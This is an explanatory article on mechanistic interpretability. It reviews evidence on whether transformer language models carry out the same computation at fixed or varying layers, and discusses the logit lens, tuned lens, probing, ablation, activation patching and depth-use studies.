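# Do language models perform the same computation at different layers for different inputs? The evidence, and the limits of probing, ablating and steering at a fixed layer

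## What it means for a computation to happen at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a series of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, often report findings by layer, such as that a model retrieves a fact at layer 20 or detects the tone of a message at layer 12. The tools they build on these findings usually act at that one layer for every input. How often the layer stays the same when the input changes is an open question. The answer depends on what "at a layer" means, and the phrase has at least three easily confused meanings.

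### The residual stream

A model begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. One word can take several: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for teaching interpretability to beginners. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer computes a correction and adds it. Write h_l for the vectors after layer l, one for each token position, and f_l for everything that layer l does. Then

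h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

The running vector at a token position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it and adds a result back. Applying the update repeatedly, starting from the token vectors h_0, gives

h_l = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + ... + f_l(h_(l-1))

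After layer 12, the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the twelve layers' outputs. What one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Each layer computes its output from a stream that includes the earlier layers' outputs, so a change at layer 3 can alter the output of every later layer.

Each layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them as two successive additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

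h'_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(h_(l-1))

h_l = h'_l + MLP_l(h'_l)

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token position separately. Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow in applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

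A layer cannot use the output of later layers. An attention head in layer 6 reads the other positions as they stand after layer 5, so information that layer 8 adds to an earlier token's residual stream arrives too late for that head to use.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own learned weights, and every input goes through every layer once, in the same order. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which for four layers is f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(h_0)))), with looped models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In an ordinary transformer, layer 7 multiplies by the same matrices whatever the text is, so in the most literal sense the location of a computation never changes. But the operation those matrices carry out can differ, because the attention weights and neuron activations depend on the input. A layer may supply the city of a landmark for one prompt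 but not for another. Since layers do not share weights, an operation can run at layer 4 on one prompt and at layer 9 on another only if training has produced suitable weights in both layers.

### Reading and changing a layer's state

Researchers can find out what happens at a layer either by reading the state there or by changing it and watching the output.

The logit lens is a way of reading. At the end of the stack the model normalises the last state and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with an intermediate state:

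logits_l = W_U · LN(h_l)

Here LN is the final normalisation. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, spell out what this assumes. The model's real output comes from h_l plus the contributions of all the remaining layers, and the lens treats those contributions as zero. If an intermediate state holds the answer in a form that W_U does not fit, the lens will miss it. (The tuned lens, a variant with a learned correction for each layer, reduces this mismatch.)

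A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property y, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the state at one layer:

y = g(W_p · h_l + b_p)

W_p and b_p are learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the state but not, as Barez and colleagues stress, that the model relies on it, because a state can contain information that no later layer uses.

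Ablation changes the computation by taking something out. Researchers overwrite the output a of a component (a layer, a head, a single neuron) with zero, or with its average over a dataset:

a ← 0, or a ← mean(a)

Then they see which behaviour breaks. The average is the slightly better choice, because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. Run the model on a source prompt and save its internal states. Run it on a similar prompt, overwrite one state with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves:

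h_l(prompt) ← h_l(source prompt)

Ablating a state disturbs everything it carried, including the language of the text and the fact that the text is about a place. Patching, which copies a state from one prompt's run into another's, tests only what differs between the prompts. That is the landmark if the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", or the language if the second prompt is instead an Italian version of the first. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary for it.

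A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the state, with a chosen strength α, in order to push the model's behaviour one way:

h_l ← h_l + α · v

Researchers often compute the steering vector v as the average state over examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average over examples of its opposite. A fixed-layer method applies a probe, an ablation or a steering vector at the same layer for every input.

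### Three meanings of "where"

An imaginary model with 16 layers is given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". In layer 5, an attention head copies the identity of the landmark to the last token position, where the model predicts the next word. In layer 6, the MLP uses the landmark's identity to look up the city and adds a vector that represents Rome. W_U can't turn this vector into a word until layer 9 converts it, and from then on the logit lens ranks "Rome" first. The later layers don't change the answer. A researcher then patches the last position with states from a run on "The Louvre is in the city of", one layer at a time, and in a separate experiment removes the output of each layer.

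| Layer | Logit lens shows "Rome" after it | Patching the state after it changes the answer | Removing its output breaks the answer | Its weights hold the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For a given input, the readout layer is the earliest layer at which the answer can be decoded from the residual stream. For this lookup, it is layer 9. The executing layer is the one whose weights carry out the operation, which here is layer 6. A causal layer is any layer at which changing the internal state changes the output. At the last position, layers 5 to 16 are all causal.

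Patching the state after layer 12 changes "Rome" to "Paris", even though layer 12 contributes nothing to the lookup. As the sum above shows, that state includes all the earlier contributions, so the patch also copies the result of the lookup. Heimersheim and Nanda ask readers to keep this in mind whenever a patch at a late component restores a behaviour. The set of causal layers also depends on the token position. At the landmark itself, a patch works only up to layer 4, because the head in layer 5 has already read from that position before any later patch is applied.

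A readout layer depends on the decoder. A probe trained on states after layer 6 might well detect the vector for Rome three layers before the logit lens does. A probe might even succeed after layer 5 if its training teaches it which landmark goes with which city, and in that case the probe has done the lookup before the model has. For this reason, Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, separate whether a model represents a quantity from whether it uses that quantity as an intermediate step towards its answer. A readable attribute may also have no effect at the layer where it is easiest to read. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, trace this possibility to the residual stream, which carries an early feature forward whether or not any later layer uses it. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) makes the same distinction using the terms "readout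 accessibility" and "intervention leverage".

The executing layer is the hardest to establish. Removing outputs narrows the search to layers 5, 6 and 9, but layer 5 only delivers the landmark and layer 9 only converts the result. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Weight Patching*. They note that a component can look essential because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, while the ability itself sits in other weights. They propose taking two models of the same design, one of which has the ability more strongly, and copying the weights of single components from that model into the other while keeping the input the same. This comes closer to identifying the executing layer than patching activations does, but it requires a suitable pair of models. Most research relies on readouts and activation patches, so most claims about where a computation happens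 concern a readout layer or a causal layer, even when they are worded as if they concern an executing one.

### One operation, many inputs

A second prompt, "The arena that Titus opened with a hundred days of games is in the city of", requires the same lookup from the Colosseum to Rome, but the model must first identify the building from its description. Suppose the model identifies the building at layer 3 for the short prompt and at layer 8 for the long one, and looks up the city one layer later, at layers 4 and 9. A probe for the city at layer 5 then detects Rome for the short prompt and nothing for the long one, although the model answers both correctly. Someone who had only this probe might conclude that the model has no information about where the arena is.

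The example assumes that layers 4 and 9 both have weights for the lookup, but only one of them might. If only layer 9 has them, the short prompt's landmark stays in the residual stream from layer 3 onward, and the lookup happens at layer 9 for both prompts. A probe for the city at layer 5 then fails on both prompts, while a probe for the landmark at layer 5 still succeeds only on the short one. If only layer 4 has them, the long prompt's landmark appears too late for layer 4 to use, and the model has to produce "Rome" in some other way or get the answer wrong.

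To define how often the layer changes for one operation, such as finding the city a landmark is in, let ℓ(x) be the layer at which the operation happens on input x. The distribution of ℓ(x) over the inputs that require the operation gives the share at layer 4, the share at layer 9, and so on. If ℓ(x) is the same for nearly all of these inputs, a fixed-layer method misses few of them. If the operation happens at layer 4 on 70 of 100 prompts and at layer 9 on the other 30, a probe for the city at layer 5 misses the 30.

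Averages do not show this distribution. Suppose that removing layer 4 lowers the model's score on the hundred prompts by 70 per cent, and removing layer 9 lowers it by 30 per cent. The model might use different layers for different prompts, or it might split the work on every prompt, with seven tenths done at layer 4 and three tenths at layer 9. Only measurements on single prompts can distinguish these two cases. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in the study of circuits, the subsets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. Task-level methods pool scores over a whole dataset, while query-level methods look for the circuit behind a single prompt.

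The distribution also depends on how broadly one defines the operation. If "recalling a fact" covers both the cities of landmarks and the birth years of composers, different layers may hold the two kinds of fact, and ℓ(x) will then vary even if each kind is always looked up at the same layer. The choice of prompts matters too, since ℓ(x) will probably vary less across a hundred sentences from one template than across a hundred from ordinary text. Finally, each of the three meanings of "where" has its own distribution. The lookup may always run at layer 6 while its result reaches the last position at an earlier layer in some prompts than in others, so that only the readout layer varies. Conversely, the lookup could run at layer 4 for some prompts and layer 9 for others, with both results unreadable to the logit lens until layer 11 converts them.

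There are three main views of how transformers use their layers, and each may be right about some operations and wrong about others. The first is that every layer has a fixed job. The input changes what a layer works on but not what it does, so an early landmark isn't processed until the layer that handles it. The second is that harder inputs take more layers, so the model reaches the answer later from a description of the arena than from its name. Curth and colleagues call this adaptive depth use and define it as effective depth that grows with the difficulty of the task. The third is that the same operation can happen at several depths because several layers have weights for it, and the lookup runs at whichever depth its subject is ready.

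## The view that each layer has a fixed job

One argument for fixed jobs is that layers in an ordinary transformer don't share weights, so a model can look up a fact at a second depth only if training has put a second copy of the fact there. Each copy takes up parameters that could hold something else, so training should produce a second copy only if it helps the model predict the training text.

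### What a second copy costs

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed when a model makes such copies. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data contained all the single facts, in the style of "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964", and some of the two-step conclusions that follow from them, such as the birth year of Barack's wife. Michelle is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer the model has to find before it can look up the year. The two-step training examples left out five per cent of the facts.

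The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got fewer than one in ten new two-step questions right. After roughly fifty times as much training, it got almost all of them right if they combined facts from the larger group. On two-step questions about the remaining 5 per cent of facts, it still scored zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues traced the computation in 300 examples with the logit lens and a form of activation patching. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity, and the layers above them look up the second fact. The model can therefore use a fact in the second step only if the upper layers hold a copy of it. Training had produced those copies only for facts that appeared as second steps, and the other facts were stored only in the lower layers.

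Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured the cost in bits. Suppose a model has to learn R relations (mother, boss, best friend) for each of N people, and every answer is another of the N people. One table of these facts takes

N · R · log2(N) bits

One copy of the facts for 1,000 people and 17 relations takes about 169,000 bits. Earlier research estimated that a transformer can store 2 bits per parameter, so this would require about 85,000 parameters. A second copy doubles both figures. Memorising the answer to every two-step question separately takes 17 times as many bits as one copy, or about 2.9 million.

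Their models, with between 250,000 and 15 million parameters, learned about as much as expected if they stored each fact twice. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer first, the results were consistent with storing each fact once, since the written answer goes back in at the first layer and passes through the same layers again. This evidence is indirect. The models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and probes found the bridge entity no more easily in models that seemed to combine facts than in models that seemed to memorise answers.

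If the problem arises because each layer has its own weights, sharing weights between layers should fix it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this works in a small model whose upper four layers reuse the weights of the lower four. Every fact is then available in both halves, and the model can combine facts that would be available only in the lower layers of an ordinary model.

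Storing facts in the wrong layer is not the only obstacle to combining them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training only selected layers to try to store first-step facts early and second-step facts late. The model still failed to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness when the facts are in the prompt and the model doesn't need to have stored them. Even in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, models barely learned to answer two-step questions without written reasoning. A model that can't combine two facts may therefore have both of them in suitable layers. Back-patching, which feeds a state from a late layer back into an earlier one, tests more directly whether a fact is stored in too early a layer.

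The argument from weights also gives a much stronger reason to expect fixed locations for rare facts than for small, general operations. A model has to store an enormous number of facts, and duplicating all of them would take a lot of weights. An attention head that copies the previous token needs few weights by comparison, so a model can have several at different depths. Facts that often serve as second steps in the training text are also likely to have copies.

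### Stages from the first layer to the last

Experiments on whole layers support a looser version of the view, in which each group of neighbouring layers does the same kind of work on every input. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes four stages, based on models from five families with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first stage, detokenization, attention heads read mostly from nearby tokens and join the pieces of words and names. In the second, feature engineering, the layers build up meaning. A probe for whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences becomes more accurate until about the middle layers, where the logit lens does not yet show a confident next-token prediction.

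Prediction ensembling starts around the model's midpoint, where neurons that raise the scores of particular next tokens become common. Their number peaks at about 85 per cent of the model's depth. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower token scores outnumber those that raise them and help remove unlikely candidates.

The idea of stages came from an experiment in which researchers deleted single layers, or swapped two adjacent ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes at either end of the model did the most damage, and deleting the first layer ruined the output of every model. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less than deleting one.

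This tolerance is compatible with fixed jobs, because a layer that runs one place later than usual still has its own weights and may do its usual job on a slightly different input. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the middle layers are interchangeable. The researchers replaced a block of middle layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B with copies of the centre one. Performance soon fell to the level of guessing, and the damage was far worse than when they skipped the same block. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order caused a more gradual decline, with the steepest losses on mathematics and abstract reasoning. The middle layers thus seem to work on states of a similar form but do different things with them. Two layers could still both contain the weights for one operation, even if they differ in most of what they do.

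Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, provide the strongest evidence from removing layers. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 60 to 80 per cent when they removed layer 23 from Qwen, or either layer 15 or layer 18 from Llama. The same layers were critical at all five levels of difficulty, and in four variants of each model with different further training. A loss this large makes it unlikely that the models can solve most of the problems by a route that bypasses the layer.

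There was no similar drop on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where removing any single layer lowered performance by at most 10 to 30 per cent. Each fact may depend on one fixed layer, with different facts in different layers, or a fact may be available at several layers. An average over questions can't distinguish these possibilities. The length of the answers may also partly explain the contrast with mathematics. A worked solution runs to many tokens and one mistake can spoil it, so a layer with a modest effect on each token could still look critical. Small losses are also hard to interpret, because other layers sometimes compensate for a missing one.

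More recent work still divides the model's layers into stages, but not always the same number of stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) describes three, in which the model turns language into concepts, reasons with them and turns the result back into language. It also rejects the idea that one layer matters most for every task.

### What the second half of the stack contributes

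Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether models use later layers to build on the results of earlier ones. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and 10 random examples from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They began with the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream that it joins:

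‖f_l(h_(l-1))‖ / ‖h_(l-1)‖

This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Part of the decline is expected, because the stream grows as outputs accumulate, so each new one changes it less. But the direction of the outputs changes at the same point. In most of the first half, layer outputs tend to oppose what the stream already contains, which suggests that they erase or replace information. From the middle onward, they mostly strengthen what is there.

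A layer with a small output could still matter a great deal to the layers above it, so the researchers also skipped layers. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer s, and measured how much the output of each later layer l changed:

‖f_l(h_(l-1)) − f_l(h'_(l-1))‖ / ‖f_l(h_(l-1))‖

Here h' is the state in the run without layer s. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest change over all tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it but changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers evidently perform important computation on the current token without depending much on one another.

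In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model then made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. If the late layers computed intermediate results for later tokens to use, skipping them should have affected those tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token. Results from the logit lens support this conclusion, since its predictions start to approach the model's final ones at about the same depth.

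Residual erasure tests how long a model keeps using each token in a single prompt. It replaces the token's state after one layer with an average state that carries no information about the prompt, measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens change, and repeats this at every layer. If a model solved a sum in stages, the numbers for the last step should matter until a later layer than the numbers for the first. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle layers, and then stopped mattering. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again contributed little.

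The last experiment compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the large model's state from the small model's. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers rather than adding new kinds of computation. They tested only one pair of models because of the compute required.

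The results for other Llama and Qwen models are mostly similar, and the final version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds the OLMo 2 family. Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to work independently of one another, and it starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40.

Training also affects how models use their layers. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, all of them, including those with the ordinary design, used more depth for later steps of a calculation. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models use their layers more effectively if they start shallow and gain middle layers during training. A weak second half is common among current models, but these results suggest that the architecture does not require it.

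### Difficulty and the depth score

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced the results of layer skipping to one number. Let e_l be the importance of layer l, measured by how much skipping it changes the later layers' work on later tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + ... + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_L)

In a model with four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the depth score is 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the score is 3. A model that relied more on its later layers for hard problems would have a higher score on those problems.

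They calculated the score on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of factual steps. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of steps. The score stayed essentially flat as either increased.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to 12 models based on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their tasks were HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K and AIME24, a demanding contest for secondary-school students. They defined effective depth as the layer at which a model passes from building up its answer to refining it, and located that layer in three ways:

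- the layer at which outputs stop opposing the residual stream and start to reinforce it
- the layer at which the gap between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum (the gap is a KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ)
- the first layer at which the lens's five likeliest tokens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

Three of the 12 models show the range of results.

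| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Direction of outputs | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Gap to final prediction | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (48 layers) | Direction of outputs | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| | Gap to final prediction | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Direction of outputs | 17 | 16 | 17 |
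| | Gap to final prediction | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| | Top-five overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |

Effective depth doesn't consistently increase with difficulty. Measured by the gap to the final prediction, it is one to four layers greater on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in the 1.5B and 14B models, the same in the 7B models, and one or two layers smaller in the 32B models. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth per token either, and Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better results to the longer text. The three measures of depth differ by as much as 22 layers for the same model and task. On GSM8K, the transition in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is at layer 1 by one measure and layer 23 by another. Hu and colleagues call the measures somewhat unstable.

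### What a flat score leaves open

A model can use the same total depth for every input and still do a given operation at different layers. For example, a model might have to look up a city and choose the language of its answer. For one prompt it looks up the city at layer 4 and chooses the language at layer 9, and for another it does the reverse. If both layers are equally important, the depth score is 6.5 for both prompts, although each operation has moved by five layers.

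Pooling examples can hide movement between layers even when there is only one operation. Because the importances come from the largest effects across a group of examples, a layer that matters for one prompt can count as much as a layer that matters for all of them. Suppose the model looks up the city at layer 4 for 19 of 20 easy prompts and at layer 9 for the other one, while for 20 hard prompts it does so at layer 9 for 19 and at layer 4 for one. Both groups show a large effect at both layers and can have the same score.

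Measurements that average over tokens have a related weakness. Most tokens in a worked solution are ordinary words and symbols, even when the problem is hard, and the model can write down intermediate results instead of computing everything in one pass. For this reason, Curth and colleagues, whose study of family relations disputes both sets of findings, object to averaging over whole answers and test only single-token answers. Grouping layers together can also make different paths look the same. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes 23 cases from Qwen3-0.6B in which the paths behind individual outputs differed strongly but all showed the same pattern when grouped into early, middle and late layers.

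Csordás and colleagues could reply to part of this. They took maxima because some late layers might matter only for the rare problems that need deep computation, and an average could dilute those cases. If the hard problems had used layers that the easy ones never used, the score should have risen. They could also note that residual erasure examines one prompt at a time, and that it showed no delay for the later steps of a calculation. Hu and colleagues could add that they found no steady trend across 12 models, whichever measure they used.

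These replies are good evidence against a general shift to later layers on harder problems, but they don't establish that each operation stays at a fixed layer. Residual erasure shows how long a token's state matters to the output, and the operation that uses that state could run at any layer before that point. In the 32-layer Llama model, for example, an addition could happen at layer 8 for one prompt and layer 14 for another while the numbers remained important until layer 16 in both. Csordás and colleagues suggest that models with a fixed depth may have to learn different circuits for different situations. If two of those circuits include the same operation at different depths, the layer where it runs will depend on the input.

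Their results do limit where such movement could matter for later tokens. In the Llama models, any result that later tokens use has to come almost entirely from the first half of the layers, but in Llama 3.1 70B that half is about 40 layers. A lookup that ran at layer 12 for one prompt and layer 30 for another would be consistent with the flat depth scores.

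## The view that harder inputs take more layers

Most of the evidence that harder inputs take more layers comes from decoding one token at a time, whereas the flat depth scores behind the fixed-job view came from measurements that pool many tokens. Researchers turn the residual stream after every layer into a prediction and record the first layer where the model's eventual answer appears, which is the readout layer for that token. The main dispute is whether a later readout layer means that the model has done more work.

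### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens by decoding the states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, layer by layer. The predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one and often came close to it long before the last layer. Many intermediate predictions were wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the decoded continuation was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". Some predictions that look easy settled very late. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" appeared only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from a few words back.

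The logit lens works less well on many other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the top token it decodes is often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M.

One problem is that the lens leaves out what the remaining layers would add. If those layers add nearly the same vector on every input, the output matrix W_U relies on that vector, and without it the lens favours certain words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over many positions and comparing the result with the average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the average final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

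The directions in which the states vary also change gradually from layer to layer, and a few dimensions have very large values in some layers but not in others. W_U fits the states at the last layer, so using it to read a state is more likely to give a wrong result the earlier the layer.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

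TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U · LN(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The vector stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix converts the state to the form that W_U expects. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average, over a large sample of text, of

KL(p_final ‖ p_lens)

where p_final is the model's final prediction and p_lens is the prediction that the lens decodes at layer l. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model doesn't know.

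Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model by erasing single directions from the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This supports the lens as a decoder, but a word that can be decoded may play no part in the computation, as Barez and colleagues note of the logit lens.

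Belrose and colleagues then used the tuned lens to measure difficulty. They defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to that example stopped changing. On all 11 multiple-choice tasks they report, examples that took longer to learn tended to have greater prediction depths, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks.

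### Early guesses and later corrections

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The researchers gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top guess after each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of these guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions.

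Later layers replaced most early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80 per cent of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, so their best guess is a common word, which later layers replace as more context becomes available.

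Gupta and colleagues also argue that easier predictions need fewer layers. When the final prediction was a determiner, such as "the" or "a", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it around layer 20. As a check, they simulated an early exit by taking the tuned lens's top word at an intermediate layer as the output. At layer 10, this output matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

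When a fact's answer takes several tokens, the first token tends to take more layers than the later ones. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank in Pythia-6.9B at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. One-token answers took about 15 layers. These averages cover only correct answers, and the facts differ between positions. For two-token answers, the Pythia-6.9B data include 353 first tokens and 2,085 second tokens. Among incorrect answers, later tokens still tended to reach the top rank at earlier layers than first tokens, but the first token of a longer answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer.

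The last group of experiments used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU (exam questions with options A to D) and SST (judging whether a text is positive or negative). The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this order with activation patching. They copied the state at the answer position from an SST run into an MMLU run at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. In three of the models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options on top. The two layers did not match in Llama3-8B, because words such as "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top guesses for longer.

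### Frequent words as default guesses

The result for function words has a simpler explanation. A frequent word may be readable at early layers because it is the default guess, whether or not any computation has finished.

The training objective of the tuned lens makes this precise. Suppose the state after layer 1 contained no information about the text. The lens would then have to decode the same distribution q for every prompt, and the q with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the final predictions:

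q(w) = average of p_final(w) over all prompts

The top guess under q is the same common word everywhere, say "the". The lens is therefore right from layer 1 on prompts where the model ends up predicting "the", but wrong until much later on prompts where it ends up predicting "violin". This makes the average readout layer lower for "the" even if the model goes through the same steps in both cases.

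Gupta and colleagues accept much of this. They explain the early guesses in nearly the same way, and they link the result for function words to that explanation. They also tested whether the lens inflates frequent words. In Pythia-6.9B, the average probability it gave each token was close to the final layer's average. When they trained a new lens in which the token "the" counted a thousand times less, "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. These checks make a fault in the lens's training unlikely, but they don't resolve the objection. A lens with no information about the text could match the final averages perfectly. The early-exit check has the same weakness, because a lens that always gives "the" agrees with the model whenever the model predicts "the".

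The results also depend on the choice of decoder. With the logit lens, most of the top guesses in early layers are rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) also applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, and found that tokens settle late in most of the models.

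One way round the problem is to measure where a word's probability changes instead of where the word first comes top. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, did this for ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models to find out whether people read late-settling words more slowly. (They do, slightly.) Let s_i be the surprisal of the word that actually comes next, as decoded after layer i. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it falls as the word becomes more likely. In a model with L layers, the resolution depth D is the average position of the change, weighted by its size:

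D = Σ v_i · |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|, where v_i = (i − ½)/L

Imagine a four-layer model in which both "the" and "violin" end at a surprisal of 2 bits, a probability of 25 per cent.

| Word | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| "violin" | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 |

At 4 bits, "the" has a probability of about 6 per cent, which can be enough to make it the top guess from the start. Its first appearance is earlier than the other word's, but its resolution depth is much later because nothing in the text affects its probability until layer 3.

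The real models show a similar reversal. Riccio and Maturo compared words with about the same final surprisal in eight collections of English text, which gave 80 combinations of text and model. The late-resolving words were more frequent than the early-resolving ones in 65 combinations, and more often function words in 60. The difference in function words was modest, with a median share of 55 per cent among late-resolving words and 50 per cent among early-resolving ones. "The" was common in both groups, so the same word can resolve at different depths in different contexts. This is good evidence that function words appear early in Gupta and colleagues' results largely because they are default guesses. However, both studies rely on the published tuned lenses, and Riccio and Maturo note that the 2025 version of the tuned lens paper describes these as severely undertrained.

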